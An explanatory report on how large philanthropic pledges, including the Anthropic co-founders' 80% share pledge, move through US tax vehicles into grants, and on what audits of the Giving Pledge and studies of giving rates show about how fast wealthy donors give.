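# How reliably pledged fortunes turn into grants, and what that means for AI safety funding

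## The steps between a pledge and a grant

A philanthropic pledge is a promise, usually not legally binding, to give a stated share of one's wealth to charity. Signatories of the Giving Pledge, which a group of very rich people first signed in 2010, publicly promise to give away more than half of their wealth, and others have made similar promises since. In one of the largest, the seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, each promised 80% of their shares in the company to philanthropic causes, though they can change their minds. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a valuation of $112 billion for the promised shares, based on the $83 a share at which Anthropic sold stock to the public in November 2026.

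Organisations that work on AI safety (technical research on keeping advanced AI systems under control, and policy work on their risks) would like to know how much of this money will reach them and when. The $112 billion figure is little help, because it is the value of shares that the founders mostly cannot sell yet and for which they have chosen no recipients. Before any of it pays a researcher's salary, the shares have to become transferable, the founders have to part with them, somebody has to decide on grants, and a charity has to hire people.

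### From paper wealth to spending

A pledged fortune starts as shares, which the founder cannot spend directly and whose price changes. In October 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at $79.4 billion, using the price from a private funding round, the latest then available. At the closing price on November 23, the pledge was worth about $118 billion, though the founders had given nothing in between. Because they have promised a percentage rather than a dollar amount, the eventual recipients bear all the risk of changes in the share price.

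The next step is liquidity, when holders can turn shares into cash or give them away. This usually comes with a stock-market listing, though insiders can rarely sell at once. After Anthropic's listing, a lock-up bars most holders from selling for up to 180 days and the co-founders for up to 365, with part of the founders' stock eligible for release around the halfway mark. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Holders who are able to give may still not do so. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, made this point in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a conversation held in July 2026, when he repeated Lyell Sakaue's line that philanthropic liquidity is not philanthropic generosity.

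The donor then transfers shares or cash to a charitable vehicle, such as a foundation. News reports of a "donation" often describe this step, and it is the one that counts towards a pledge. The vehicle may hold the money for a week or for decades.

A grant follows only when somebody picks a recipient. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that putting philanthropic money to use is hard and "not an automatic step".

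Last, a charity that does the charitable work itself has to spend the grant, which can take long preparation. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, spent part of 2026 building a supply chain for cheap handsets, because many more recipients would need them if donations jumped. A research institute similarly has to find more staff before it can spend a much larger grant.

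### Where the money can sit

US tax law shapes the middle of this chain more than anything a donor says in public. *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions* (2025), the IRS's guide for donors, sets out the rules for 2025 returns. A donor can claim a deduction only after giving the money or shares to a qualifying organisation. Even a signed promissory note earns no deduction until the donor pays it, so a pledge has no tax value. A foundation that has not yet made any grants qualifies just as a hospital does, so once the donor has funded one, there is no further tax reason for the donor to hurry the grants.

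The simplest route is a direct gift to a working charity. The donor takes the tax deduction when the gift is made and gives up control of the money, apart from any conditions attached to the gift. No payout rule applies because no intermediary holds the money.

A private foundation is a charity that one donor or family usually funds and controls. The donor gets a tax deduction when funding it, can sit on its board and can choose its grants. In exchange, the law requires the foundation to distribute about 5% of its assets each year. The Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout* explains the calculation. The foundation averages the market value of its investments over twelve months, subtracts 1.5% for working cash, takes 5% of the remainder and subtracts the tax it paid on investment income. With $1 million in assets and $1,000 of tax, it must distribute $48,250.

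This duty is looser than it sounds. A foundation has until the end of the following tax year to meet it, so a new one can lawfully pay out nothing in its first year. Reasonable administrative costs and some investments with a charitable purpose count towards the total, although grants normally make up more than 93% of what most foundations spend. Grants to public charities also count, and the sponsors of donor-advised funds are public charities, so a foundation can in principle meet its quota by moving money into one of these funds, where it is again held for later grants. For certain major projects, a foundation may also set funds aside for up to 60 months, according to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*. But a foundation that misses the target owes a 30% tax on the shortfall, and a further 100% if it fails to make up the shortfall within 90 days of official notice.

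A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity, such as Fidelity Charitable. Once the donor contributes, the sponsor has legal control of the assets, and the donor keeps what the IRS calls "advisory privileges" over grants and investments. The donor takes the full deduction immediately, but no law requires the account ever to pay anything out. In *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* (2026), Nick Allardice of GiveDirectly and David Goldberg of Founders Pledge say they think the incentives make this worse, because sponsors typically earn fees on the assets they hold and so gain nothing financially when money leaves. Both men run organisations that would benefit from faster grants, so their view calls for some caution. Donor-advised funds as a group also pay out a larger share of their assets than foundations do, though that average is weak evidence of how much a single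 account will pay out when its owner is busy and undecided.

Some donors use a limited liability company (LLC) instead. An LLC is an ordinary business entity, so a donor who moves shares into their own LLC gets no deduction until it gives to a qualifying charity. The owner keeps complete control, faces no payout rule and can take the shares back. Anthropic uses an LLC for its corporate giving. It has contributed 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, to its Public Benefit Fund, a wholly owned LLC. As of November 23, 2026, it had announced no timetable for distributing them.

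An LLC can also fund political organisations and groups whose purpose is lobbying, which a charity cannot easily do. Gifts to these groups are not tax-deductible, whichever route the donor uses. This affects AI governance, where some of the work is lobbying.

### Why donors give shares instead of cash

Suppose a founder's shares cost $1 million and are now worth $100 million. If the founder sells them and tax takes a quarter of the gain (a round figure for illustration), about $75 million is left to give. If the founder donates the shares instead, nobody pays tax on the gain and the charity can sell them for the full $100 million. A founder who has held the shares for more than a year can also generally deduct their full market value. Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argued in the Asterisk conversation that this treatment of appreciated stock distorts American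 philanthropy more than donor-advised funds do.

A donor who gives shares without a public market price to a typical private foundation can deduct only their cost, which for a founder may be close to zero. Someone who wants a foundation therefore has a good reason to wait until the company lists. Donor-advised funds don't have this restriction, which helps explain why, according to Allardice and Goldberg, the financial industry is ready to offer them to employees who hold shares in a company about to list.

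The other condition is a cap on each year's deductions, which ranges from 60% of the donor's income down to 20%, with gifts of long-held shares towards the lower end. The excess carries forward for five years, as a worked example from the accounting firm EisnerAmper shows. The cap is severe for the largest donors because paper wealth does not count as income. A founder with a steady income of $50 million who gives $800 million in shares to a public charity, under a 30% cap, can deduct $15 million a year for six years, or $90 million in all. Avoiding capital-gains tax matters far more to such a founder than the deduction, and the best year for a large transfer is one with large stock sales, which raise income and therefore the cap. That is often the year of the liquidity event, when the donor has had the least time to think about grants.

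### Whether, when and for what

People who argue about pledges tend to treat three questions as one: whether donors keep their pledges, how long they take to do so, and what the money ends up paying for. Each question has different evidence and different measures.

A *fulfilment rate* measures whether people keep their promises. For a group, it is the share of pledgers who have given what they promised. For one person, it is gifts to date divided by gifts plus remaining wealth. An individual's rate can fall even if their intentions haven't changed. Somebody who has given $200 million and still holds $800 million in shares has a rate of 20%, but if those shares double in price, the rate drops to 11%.

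Speed needs two measures because money can stall in two places. The *giving rate* is what a donor gives in a year, to any charitable vehicle, as a share of total wealth. The *payout rate* is what a foundation or fund pays out in a year as a share of the assets it holds. In the Asterisk conversation, Berger thought the new AI donors might reasonably spend about 10% of their philanthropic assets a year. Reich replied that giving rates among the wealthy have hovered around 1% or 1.5%. Both can be right, because Berger's figure is a payout rate on money already committed to a vehicle, while Reich's is a giving rate, which measures how much donors commit in the first place. The two rates also multiply. If a donor worth $1 billion gives 1.5% to a foundation, and the foundation pays out 5% of that $15 million, working charities receive $750,000.

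None of these rates measures what a grant is for. In November 2026 Anthropic promised $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits through a donor-advised fund sponsored by the San Francisco Foundation. Canelakes reported that the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, the charity GLIDE and a firefighters' toy programme. An auditor would count those grants as prompt giving, though they do nothing for alignment research.

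### One billion dollars, followed through

In a hypothetical timeline of these steps, a founder owns 12.5 million shares in a private company, worth $100 each in its last funding round, and pledges 80% of them (10 million shares, or $1 billion). The share price stays at $100, and the foundation does only the minimum the law requires. The deadlines follow a rule in the accounting firm Frank Rimerman's *Private Foundation* guide, which gives the example of a foundation whose 2026 payout is due on December 31, 2027.

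| Date | What happens | Total the foundation must have paid out |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2026 | The founder announces the pledge | $0 |
| November 30, 2026 | The company lists; a 365-day lock-up begins | $0 |
| November 30, 2027 | The lock-up ends | $0 |
| December 1, 2027 | The founder transfers all 10 million shares to a new private foundation | $0 |
| December 31, 2027 | The foundation's first tax year, one month long, ends | $0 |
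| December 31, 2028 | The payout for 2027 falls due (one-twelfth of a year's 5%) | $4 million |
| December 31, 2029 | The payout for 2028 falls due | $53 million |
| December 31, 2030 | The payout for 2029 falls due | $102 million |

On December 1, 2027, the founder has kept the pledge completely. The fulfilment rate rises from zero to the promised 80%, and the giving rate for the year is also 80%, which almost no living donor could match. The foundation's payout rate for 2027 is zero. It makes its first required payout 34 months after the announcement, and nearly five years after the announcement it has paid out about a tenth of the money. Suppose the foundation sends the whole $49 million due at the end of 2029 to an AI safety institute, which recruits through 2030 and spends the grant over three years. The institute would then pay some of the salaries in late 2032.

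These are the slowest dates the law allows, and the foundation could grant the entire billion in its first week. If the founder had given the shares directly to working charities, they could have sold them in December 2027 and started hiring in January. With a donor-advised fund or an LLC, the right-hand column would be $0 in every row, however long the table, and with an LLC the founder would also still own the shares. The share price could change too. If it halves during the lock-up, the founder can hand over every promised share on time and the foundation will still open with only $500 million.

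## What audits of the Giving Pledge found

Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates launched the Giving Pledge in 2010, after a series of dinners at which they urged other billionaires to give more. Forty signers, all American, went public that August. According to The Giving Pledge's *Fact Sheet* (2026), signers promise to give away the majority of their wealth "in their lifetime or wills", and more than 250 philanthropists from 31 countries have joined. Signers must be worth at least $1 billion, or have given away enough to fall below that amount. In *My Philanthropic Pledge* (2010), Buffett promised to give away more than 99% of his wealth during his lifetime or at death.

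The organisation behind the Pledge holds no money, favours no cause and does not check what anybody gives. Buffett called it a "moral pledge" from the start (Schleifer, 2026, *The Billionaire Backlash Against a Philanthropic Dream*, New York Times). The wording also leaves the amount open, since half of a fortune could mean half of its value on the day of signing, at its peak or at death. For some signers, these differ by tens of billions of dollars. Anyone checking whether signers keep their word has to choose a definition and collect the figures from outside sources.

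### How the 2025 audit worked

The fullest attempt at an audit is *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan et al., 2025), a report for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive American think tank. The report advocates higher taxes on large fortunes and faster payouts from foundations, and it calls the Pledge "unfulfilled, unfulfillable". That is a reason to check its arithmetic, and some of it is wrong, though not all the mistakes favour the report's case.

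The researchers counted a couple or family that signed together as one signer, which gave 256 signers, 194 of them American. Public records are best for people who have long been in the public eye, so the researchers focused on the 57 Americans who signed in 2010 and the 22 American signers who had died by 2025, whatever year they signed. Fourteen people or couples belong to both groups.

Collins and colleagues took wealth figures from Forbes's billionaire list as of April 21, 2025. To count gifts, they started with the tax returns of private foundations, which name large donors and grant recipients. These returns go back only about 25 years, and most of the latest covered 2023. They then added Forbes's and the Chronicle of Philanthropy's lists of major donors, a commercial database of rich people called Wealth-X, and press reports. Where they could, they counted gifts already made and left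 out promised ones. They credited signers with gifts from private companies the signers owned.

They then calculated each living signer's fulfilment rate, dividing gifts to date by gifts plus remaining wealth. The denominator includes gifts because a donor who had given nothing would still own at least that much more. A rate of 50% means the donor has given away as much as they have left. John Arnold, a former energy trader, and his wife Laura have given an estimated $4.76 billion and have $2.93 billion left. Their rate is 4.76 ÷ (4.76 + 2.93), or 62%.

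The formula values gifts at the price on the day of the gift and remaining wealth at today's price, so a donor's rate falls if the price of their remaining shares rises after the gift. Suppose a founder gives away half of their shares in a growing company, a gift worth $500 million, and the price then quadruples. The remaining shares are now worth $2 billion, so the formula gives a rate of 20%, even though the founder gave away half of the shares.

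### One couple among the living

At least one member of 43 of the 57 original couples and individuals was still alive in 2025, and 32 of these signers were still billionaires. Among the 32, the audit found only the Arnolds past the halfway mark. As a group, the 32 had given away 17.8% of their combined wealth. They were worth $908 billion, which was 283% more than in 2010, or 166% more after inflation. (The report describes this as growth of almost 19% a year, which is simply 283 divided by 15. The compound rate is about 9.4%.)

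The formula gives very different rates for the best-known signers in the group. The rates below are based on the audit's estimates of gifts and wealth in spring 2025.

| 2010 signer | Given so far | Remaining wealth | Fulfilment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laura and John Arnold | $4.76 billion | $2.93 billion | 62% |
| George Lucas and Mellody Hobson | $3.6 billion | $4.7 billion | 43% |
| Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates | $58 billion | $136 billion | 30% |
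| Warren Buffett | $55 billion | $162 billion | 25% |
| Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan | $9.8 billion | $173 billion | 5% |
| Larry Ellison | about $1 billion | $162 billion | 0.6% |

Buffett and the Gateses account for $113 billion, more than half of the $206 billion that the audit credits to all the 2010 signers. The group's average of 17.8% is therefore a poor guide to a typical member.

Even for the Arnolds, whether they have given away half their wealth depends on the method of counting. Schleifer reports that Forbes estimates they have given away "over 40 percent" of their net worth, which may put them short of half. The estimates most likely differ because of how they treat the couple's foundation. The audit's total includes everything the Arnolds put into it, while a total of the grants it has paid out would be lower.

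The report also says that only one couple among *all* living 2010 signers has fulfilled the pledge, but its published results don't support that, because they cover the 32 who are still billionaires and leave out the 11 who are not. The report says seven of those 11 dropped off the billionaire list largely because they gave so much away, so leaving them out makes living signers look worse than they are. David and Barbara Green, the founders of the Hobby Lobby craft stores, had a fortune that peaked at $13.7 billion, and they gave ownership of the company to an undisclosed charity. If that transfer counts as a gift, the Greens have given far more than half. Others among the seven started with little more than $1 billion, so a modest gift could have taken them below the threshold. If all seven have given half, the count rises from one in 32 to eight in 43, or 19%.

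Hidden gifts are another source of error. Donor-advised funds don't disclose who contributes to them, LLCs disclose only what they choose to, and some donors prefer to stay anonymous. Ken and Elaine Langone, for example, usually give without publicity and have no private foundation. The audit found $371 million in public gifts from them, against a fortune of $8.9 billion, but couldn't count any gifts they kept private. Fortune (2025) reported that about a quarter of signers had known donations of less than $1 million over the previous ten years, but that figure also leaves out hidden gifts.

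The Chronicle of Philanthropy had the same trouble earlier, when it tried to list what American signers had put into their foundations between 2010 and 2017. *How Much U.S. Giving Pledge Members Donate to Their Foundations* covers only 74 of them, because the Chronicle couldn't find a foundation for the others or couldn't tell who had contributed. The choice of years can also mislead. The Chronicle's *Has the Giving Pledge Changed Giving?* lists contributions of $0 over the period for the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore and his wife. They had already endowed their foundation with about $5 billion in the early 2000s.

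Secrecy could easily hide the true record of a couple like the Langones, but it can't explain why the group as a whole is so far from giving half. A giving rate of 17.8%, with $908 billion of wealth remaining, implies gifts of about $197 billion. To have reached half, the group would need to have given another $711 billion without anyone noticing. By comparison, all individuals in the US together gave $392 billion in 2024.

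The figures are also from 2025, and a few signers have given quickly since. MacKenzie Scott signed in 2019, after her divorce from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, so she isn't in the 2010 group. By December 2024 she had given almost $19 billion and had $24 billion left, a rate of 44%. *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026) reports that she gave another $7.2 billion in 2025. She has therefore given away more than half, unless her remaining fortune is now above $26 billion.

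### Eight of the 22 who died

The 22 signers who have died are a better test of whether people keep the pledge, because they can't postpone giving. Collins and colleagues found that eight of them, or 36%, had given away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. The average dead signer had given 43%.

The most complete case of a signatory giving away a fortune is Chuck Feeney, the duty-free retailer whose example helped inspire the Pledge. He gave away more than $8 billion through his foundation, the Atlantic Philanthropies, which began to spend down its assets in 2012 and closed in 2020. When he died in 2023, he had no fortune left to bequeath.

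The report is unclear on whether Feeney is one of the eight signers who fulfilled the pledge. It says that eight did, "including Feeney", and that the "remaining 13" did not, which makes 21 people instead of 22. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) names all eight: Feeney, Barron Hilton, Lorry Lokey, Boone Pickens, Victoria Sant, and three couples, the Sandlers, the Stanleys and the Stowerses. Feeney is therefore one of the eight, and 14 others should remain. He may have been counted separately in an earlier draft, which would bring the total to 22. If a ninth signer did give half, the share who fulfilled the pledge is 41%.

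The report is also inconsistent about how much the signers were worth. It values the estates of all 22 at $43.4 billion, but says that the 14 of them who signed in 2010 were worth $59 billion when they died, so at least one figure is wrong. The lower figure fits the individual cases better. The six estates for which the report gives a value add up to $33.4 billion, including $20 billion for the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, which would leave $10 billion for the other 16. The $59 billion might include gifts that the signers made while alive. Neither total affects the count of eight, because the report assesses each signer separately.

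The report's formula for dead signers counts bequests twice, which could affect its findings. It divides all gifts, including bequests, by the sum of those gifts and the signer's wealth at death, but that wealth already includes the bequests. Someone who gave nothing while alive and left everything to charity would score 50% instead of 100%. If they left 80% to charity, they would score 44% and fail.

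The hotel heir Barron Hilton shows the difference. He gave $1 billion while alive, died with $4.5 billion and left $2.4 billion of it to the family foundation. The correct calculation divides his $3.4 billion in gifts by the $5.5 billion he would have had without the lifetime gifts, for a rate of 62%. The formula as printed gives 43%. The audit lists Hilton as a success at 77%, which matches neither calculation. For the banker David Rockefeller, it gives roughly a third, which matches the faulty formula; the correct one gives about 40%. The audit still classifies both men correctly, but it could have wrongly failed other signers who gave mostly by will and whose figures it did not publish, so the true number who passed may be higher than eight.

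Unsettled estates could also raise it. Allen gave $2 billion during his life, and nearly $1 billion from his estate had gone to his foundation by the time of the audit. Together, these gifts come to about 14% of his fortune. If his sister, who runs the foundation, directs another $8 billion from the estate to charity, he will have fulfilled the pledge.

Signers can also shrink the fortune their giving is measured against by putting assets in trusts for their heirs. Most of Rockefeller's $3.3 billion sat in trusts for his children, which left only about $700 million for charity. Albert Ueltschi, who built a flight-training business, had moved about half of his assets into trusts for his heirs before he died, so the audit measured his giving against the remaining $2.1 billion. Under his will, charities would have received nothing if there had been no estate tax in the year he died.

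Twenty-two cases are too few to give a precise rate. If they were a random sample from a larger group of signers, a 95% confidence interval around 8 of 22 would run from about 20% to 57%. But the sample isn't random, because it consists of the signers who died within 15 years of the Pledge's launch. Most were therefore already old when they signed and had had decades to give. A founder in their forties may behave quite differently, and the interval doesn't account for that possibility.

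### Where the $206 billion went

The audit counts a gift to the donor's own foundation as fulfilment, as the Pledge does. Of the $206 billion that the 2010 signers had given, about $164 billion, or 80%, went to private foundations. At least $5 billion more went to donor-advised funds, so at most $37 billion, or 18%, went directly to working charities.

A signer can therefore score well while very little money reaches working charities. Steve Case, the founder of America Online, and his wife Jean have given an estimated $142 million, almost all of it to their own foundation. In the three years before the audit, the foundation's grants totalled $10,000, all to the White House Historical Association. Over five years, it paid more than $1.5 million to trustees and its best-paid staff and counted that money towards its required distributions. Between 2014 and 2023, the hedge fund manager Paul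 Singer's foundation made 73% of its grants to donor-advised funds, from which outsiders cannot trace the money.

The formula can also understate a donor's giving. The venture capitalist John Doerr and his wife Anne put $34 million into their foundation between 2001 and 2016, mostly in shares of fast-growing companies such as Google and Amazon. The shares rose so much that the foundation has made an estimated $583 million in grants and still holds $227 million. Collins and colleagues say the Doerrs have given 0.3% of their wealth to the foundation since they signed. If the formula counted the foundation's grants instead of the couple's contributions, their rate would be nearly 5%. The foundations of the living 2010 signers paid out at a median rate of 9.2% in 2023, well above the legal minimum.

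Feeney also used a foundation, but his had a closing date, so using a foundation doesn't by itself determine how long charities have to wait. Buffett limited the delay by attaching a condition to his gifts. Since 2006 he has given Berkshire Hathaway shares to the Gates Foundation each year, on terms that required it to spend the full amount of the previous year's gift on top of the 5% required by law. Buffett has since decided that these gifts will stop when he dies, and that his children will distribute what remains through a charitable trust.

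Gates announced in May 2025 that he would give 99% of his Microsoft stock to the Gates Foundation over the next 20 years and that the foundation would then close. The stock was worth $107 billion at the time, and the foundation held another $75 billion. Gates estimated that the foundation would give out roughly $200 billion by 2045, and it plans to give $9 billion to $10 billion a year.

Collins and colleagues point out that this arithmetic may not work, because the assets will almost certainly grow. If the combined $182 billion earned 5% a year, the foundation would have to pay out about $14.6 billion a year to spend everything in 20 years. At $10 billion a year, it would still have about $150 billion in 2045. Gates would then have to give considerably more than he has planned or miss his deadline. Even so, a published closing date lets outsiders check whether he is on schedule, which they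 can't do with the Pledge alone.

At least 24 of the 57 original signers give most of their money to institutions they founded, usually medical or educational and often named after them. Under the Pledge, a gift to build a hospital wing counts as much as any other gift of the same size.

### Why 3% and 36% are both right

Of 32 living billionaire signers, one (3%) has fulfilled the pledge early, and of 22 dead signers, eight (36%) had given half their wealth by the pledge's deadline. The two percentages measure different things because living signers have not reached that deadline. Someone who plans to leave everything to charity by will can give almost nothing for decades without breaking the pledge.

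Tom Tierney, who advises wealthy donors at the consultancy Bridgespan and sits on the Gates Foundation's board, told Schleifer that most of the signers he knows plan to leave the bulk of their giving until after their death. The record of living signers, though bleak, is therefore more useful than the record of dead ones to a charity that wants to know how much will arrive in the next five years. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, is 43. If he followed the pattern Tierney describes, most of his money would probably not reach charities until after 2060.

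Neither figure shows whether signing makes people give more. Someone who signs may already intend to give, and the audit has no comparison group of similar billionaires who did not sign. Fortune (2026) points to George Soros, who never signed but has given away 76% of his wealth by Forbes's count, compared with 30% for Buffett. Soros is only one case, and there is some weak evidence that signers give more. They made up 13 of the Chronicle of Philanthropy's 50 top American donors in 2024, about a quarter, although only about 13% of American billionaires have signed. This could be because the Pledge encourages giving or because generous people are more likely to join.

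### The Pledge's reply, and who has joined or left since

When the Chronicle of Philanthropy asked about the audit, a spokeswoman for the Pledge said it had helped to create "new norms of generosity" and had mobilised billions of dollars. She did not dispute any particular figure. The Pledge criticised the audit more directly in Fortune (2025), saying that it relied on incomplete data and left out gifts to foundations. The data are incomplete, as the authors acknowledge, but the audit did count gifts to foundations, which make up 80% of its total. Taryn Jensen, who runs the Pledge, has since told Angelo that many signers have already met their commitments. The Pledge could settle the matter by publishing a list of them, but it does not track signers' progress.

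The founders disagree a little about how well the Pledge has worked. Buffett told Schleifer that he considers it "quite a success", while French Gates has said that some signers are giving on a massive scale and others "are trying or aren't ready to". Collins does not want it to shut down. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it had been useful in getting very rich people to state their plans in public and learn from each other. He blamed the way the economy is organised, more than the billionaires, for fortunes that grow faster than their owners give.

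Some critics would rather see the Pledge fade. The investor Peter Thiel says he has privately encouraged around a dozen signers to withdraw, and that most of those he has spoken to regret joining. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) called it good news that billionaires were walking away from the Pledge. These arguments are about whether such promises are wise, and they don't affect the audit's figures.

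Few signers have withdrawn from the Pledge. Brian Armstrong, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, signed in 2019 and withdrew without explanation in mid-2024. Schleifer describes this as unprecedented, because the only earlier departures were a handful of people caught up in scandals, such as Sam Bankman-Fried of the failed exchange FTX. Ellison is still on the list, but in 2025 he said he was "amending" his pledge so that he could put money into for-profit projects, including a programme at Oxford University. An auditor could hardly count such investments as charity. Thiel thinks quitting openly feels too dangerous for most signers and expects others to look for quieter ways out. If he is right, the number of withdrawals will understate how many have changed their minds.

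New signings have slowed. The Pledge gained 113 signers in its first five years, 72 in the next five and 43 in the five after that, including only four in 2024. The number rose to 14 in 2025, among them Drew Houston of Dropbox and Craig Newmark of Craigslist. No newer audit has replaced the one from 2025, which Fortune was still citing in July 2026.

The people who run the frontier labs have made different choices about signing the Giving Pledge. In May 2024, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman and Husband Among New Giving Pledge Signers* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and his husband, Oliver Mulherin, were among nine new signers. The couple said they would focus on supporting technology. Amodei had not signed as of March 2026, although the 80% he and his co-founders have promised is well above the Pledge's minimum.

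## How much the very rich give each year, and why giving lags

The audit of the Giving Pledge added up what signers had given over their lifetimes. A charity planning its next budget needs the giving rate instead, which is the share of their wealth that rich people give each year. The usual figure, 1.2%, comes from the Bridgespan Group, a nonprofit consultancy that works for both charities and wealthy donors. A stricter count puts the rate closer to 0.6%.

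### Where the 1.2% comes from

*Four Pathways to Greater Giving* (Ditkoff, Powell and colleagues, 2018) estimated that the roughly 1,800 American households worth more than $500 million gave $44.2 billion to charity in 2017, or 1.2% of their combined wealth of $3.7 trillion.

The researchers had IRS data on giving by income but not by wealth, so they added up three estimates. The first, $23.4 billion, covers gifts by living donors. They took the contributions of households with incomes of $10 million or more and assigned part of the total to the $500 million group, assuming that giving rises in proportion to wealth. They estimated bequests in a similar way, at $5.1 billion. The third estimate, $15.7 billion, covers grants by family foundations and is based on national totals and a commercial database of rich people. They put the margin of error at 10% to 15%, so by their method the true rate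 could be between 1.0% and 1.4%.

This total can count the same dollar twice, because the contributions on a donor's tax return include gifts to the donor's own foundation, and the third estimate counts what such foundations pay out. A giving rate should count money only when it leaves the donor's hands. Without the foundation grants, the total falls to $28.5 billion, or 0.8% of wealth. Gifts by living donors alone come to 0.6%.

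The share of their wealth that the very rich give each year has been stable. In Ditkoff and colleagues' series, giving doubled from $22.1 billion in 2010 to $44.2 billion in 2017, but wealth also nearly doubled, so the rate stayed between 1.0% and 1.5%. Sakaue, Lewis-LaMonica and colleagues repeated the calculation for Bridgespan in *How America's Most Generous Philanthropists Are Giving Big* (2024) and found a rate of 1.2% to 1.3% in 2023.

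Rob Reich's figure of 1% to 1.5%, from the Asterisk conversation, probably isn't independent of Bridgespan's. It matches Bridgespan's range exactly, and Reich went on to quote Lyell Sakaue, the lead author of Bridgespan's 2024 study. Inside Philanthropy's *Blowback* (2019) wrongly gives Bridgespan's 2017 rate as 1.7%.

### What tax returns show

The best independent check is *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025), which matched 98% of the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans to their tax returns for 2010 to 2020. It counted all charitable contributions on the returns, including those that didn't reduce the donor's tax. In 2018–20, these contributions averaged 0.6% of wealth a year.

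That matches Bridgespan's figure for living donors, even though this group is much richer and the economists could see each person's tax return instead of scaling up from an income bracket. Neither figure includes bequests. The returns also cast some doubt on Bridgespan's assumption that every household worth $500 million reports an income above $10 million. The top 400 reported income equal to about 2.4% of their wealth. At that ratio, a $500 million household would report only $12 million, so many households near the bottom of Bridgespan's group may report less than $10 million.

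The top 400's giving rate of 0.6% is higher than the 0.3% that Balkir and colleagues found for the US population as a whole. The gap is wider for giving as a share of economic income, which includes a person's share of the profits that their companies earn but don't pay out. The top 400 gave 11% of that income, and the population gave 1.5%. By either measure the richest Americans give more than other people do, but their giving looks small compared with the growth of their fortunes and the amounts they have promised.

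Jeffrey Bradach's *Slow Philanthropy* (2026) includes a much lower figure, citing a report in Fortune that American billionaires, worth $5.7 trillion in 2025, had given or pledged $185 billion over the previous decade. That is 0.3% of their 2025 wealth per year. But they were far less rich when the decade began, and the Pledge audit credits the 2010 signers alone with $206 billion, though over a longer period, so the tax returns are a better guide.

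### What a steady rate adds up to

If a fortune grows faster than the donor gives it away, the share given approaches a ceiling, however long the donor keeps giving. For most plausible rates, that ceiling is below half.

Suppose a fortune earns a return *r* each year and the donor gives away a fraction *g* of it. The fortune then grows at *r* − *g*. Out of each year's return, the donor gives away *g*/*r* and keeps the rest. After enough years, the original fortune is tiny compared with the returns that have piled up on it, so gifts divided by gifts plus remaining wealth (the fulfilment rate) gets closer and closer to *g*/*r*. For a donor who starts with no gifts, the exact rate after *t* years is

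*g*(*E* − 1) / (*rE* − *g*), where *E* = e^((*r* − *g*)*t*).

With a return of 7%, the results are as follows.

| Given each year | Fulfilment rate after 10 years | After 20 years | Long-run ceiling | Reaches half after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 4% | 6% | 9% | never |
| 1.2% | 8% | 12% | 17% | never |
| 2.4% | 16% | 24% | 34% | never |
| 5% | 31% | 45% | 71% | about 25 years |
| 10% | 54% | 73% | 100% | about 9 years |

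To give away half by this measure, a donor has to give more than half of the return each year, which in this example means more than 3.5% of the fortune. Ditkoff and colleagues looked for ways to double the giving of the very rich, from 1.2% to 2.4% of their wealth a year. That would have brought charities about $45 billion more a year, but the donors would still never have reached half. Reaching half is harder when a fortune grows quickly. If a founder's shares rise 20% a year, a founder who gives 5% a year will never have given away more than 25% by this measure.

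Bridgespan calculated a more demanding target, which people sometimes quote as what the Giving Pledge requires. Ditkoff and colleagues found that a donor whose fortune grows 8.8% a year would need to give more than 11% a year to "spend down half" of it in 20 years. In their example, a billionaire gives away $1.8 billion over the period and ends up with $500 million, which is a fulfilment rate of 78%. To reach a rate of 50% in 20 years with the same growth, the donor would need to give about 6% a year.

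The ceiling depends on valuing each gift at the share price on the day it is made. It doesn't apply to a promise to give a percentage of a holding, such as the 80% of their shares that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged, because a rise in the price doesn't change how many shares they have left to give. But the rate of giving still determines how long the pledge takes to fulfil. Someone who gives away 10% of their remaining shares each year will have given 80% after about 16 years. At 5% it takes about 32 years, and at 1.2% about 134.

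Real donors don't give at a steady rate, and a single large transfer can take one past half at any time. Inside Philanthropy objects that large gifts are irregular, so one year's data can make a generous person look stingy. That is a good reason not to judge an individual by a single year, but it matters much less for an average over 400 households and three years.

Sakaue and colleagues looked at the 25 Americans whom Forbes ranked as the biggest givers in 2024. Together they had donated 16% of their current wealth, and only three had donated more than half. Fifteen had said publicly that they meant to give away all or nearly all of their wealth, which would release another $720 billion. The fortunes of the living signers in the Pledge audit nearly quadrupled in 15 years, so the gifts the audit credits to them come to no more than about 2.6% of their wealth a year, and less if many of the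 gifts came before 2010. That is several times the usual rate for the very rich, but too slow to keep up with the growth of their fortunes.

The gap was especially wide in 2025. Billionaires' wealth grew by 16% (Fore, 2026, *Even as Elon Musk calls philanthropy ‘very hard’*), while giving by living Americans of all incomes rose by 1.4% after inflation.

### Unwilling or stuck

A simple explanation for why giving lags, which a reader of an earlier Bridgespan report put to Bradach, is that most billionaires want to remain billionaires, and they wouldn't if they gave away a lot of money.

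Bradach, who co-founded Bridgespan and has spent 25 years around wealthy donors, accepts that this is true of some. But he thinks many of the others are sincere and put off giving because of a series of small obstacles. The evidence for his view is much weaker than the evidence on giving rates. Most of it comes from donors explaining their own delays, and they have an obvious reason to make themselves look good. The rest comes largely from advisers, including Bridgespan, who sell help with the obstacles they describe.

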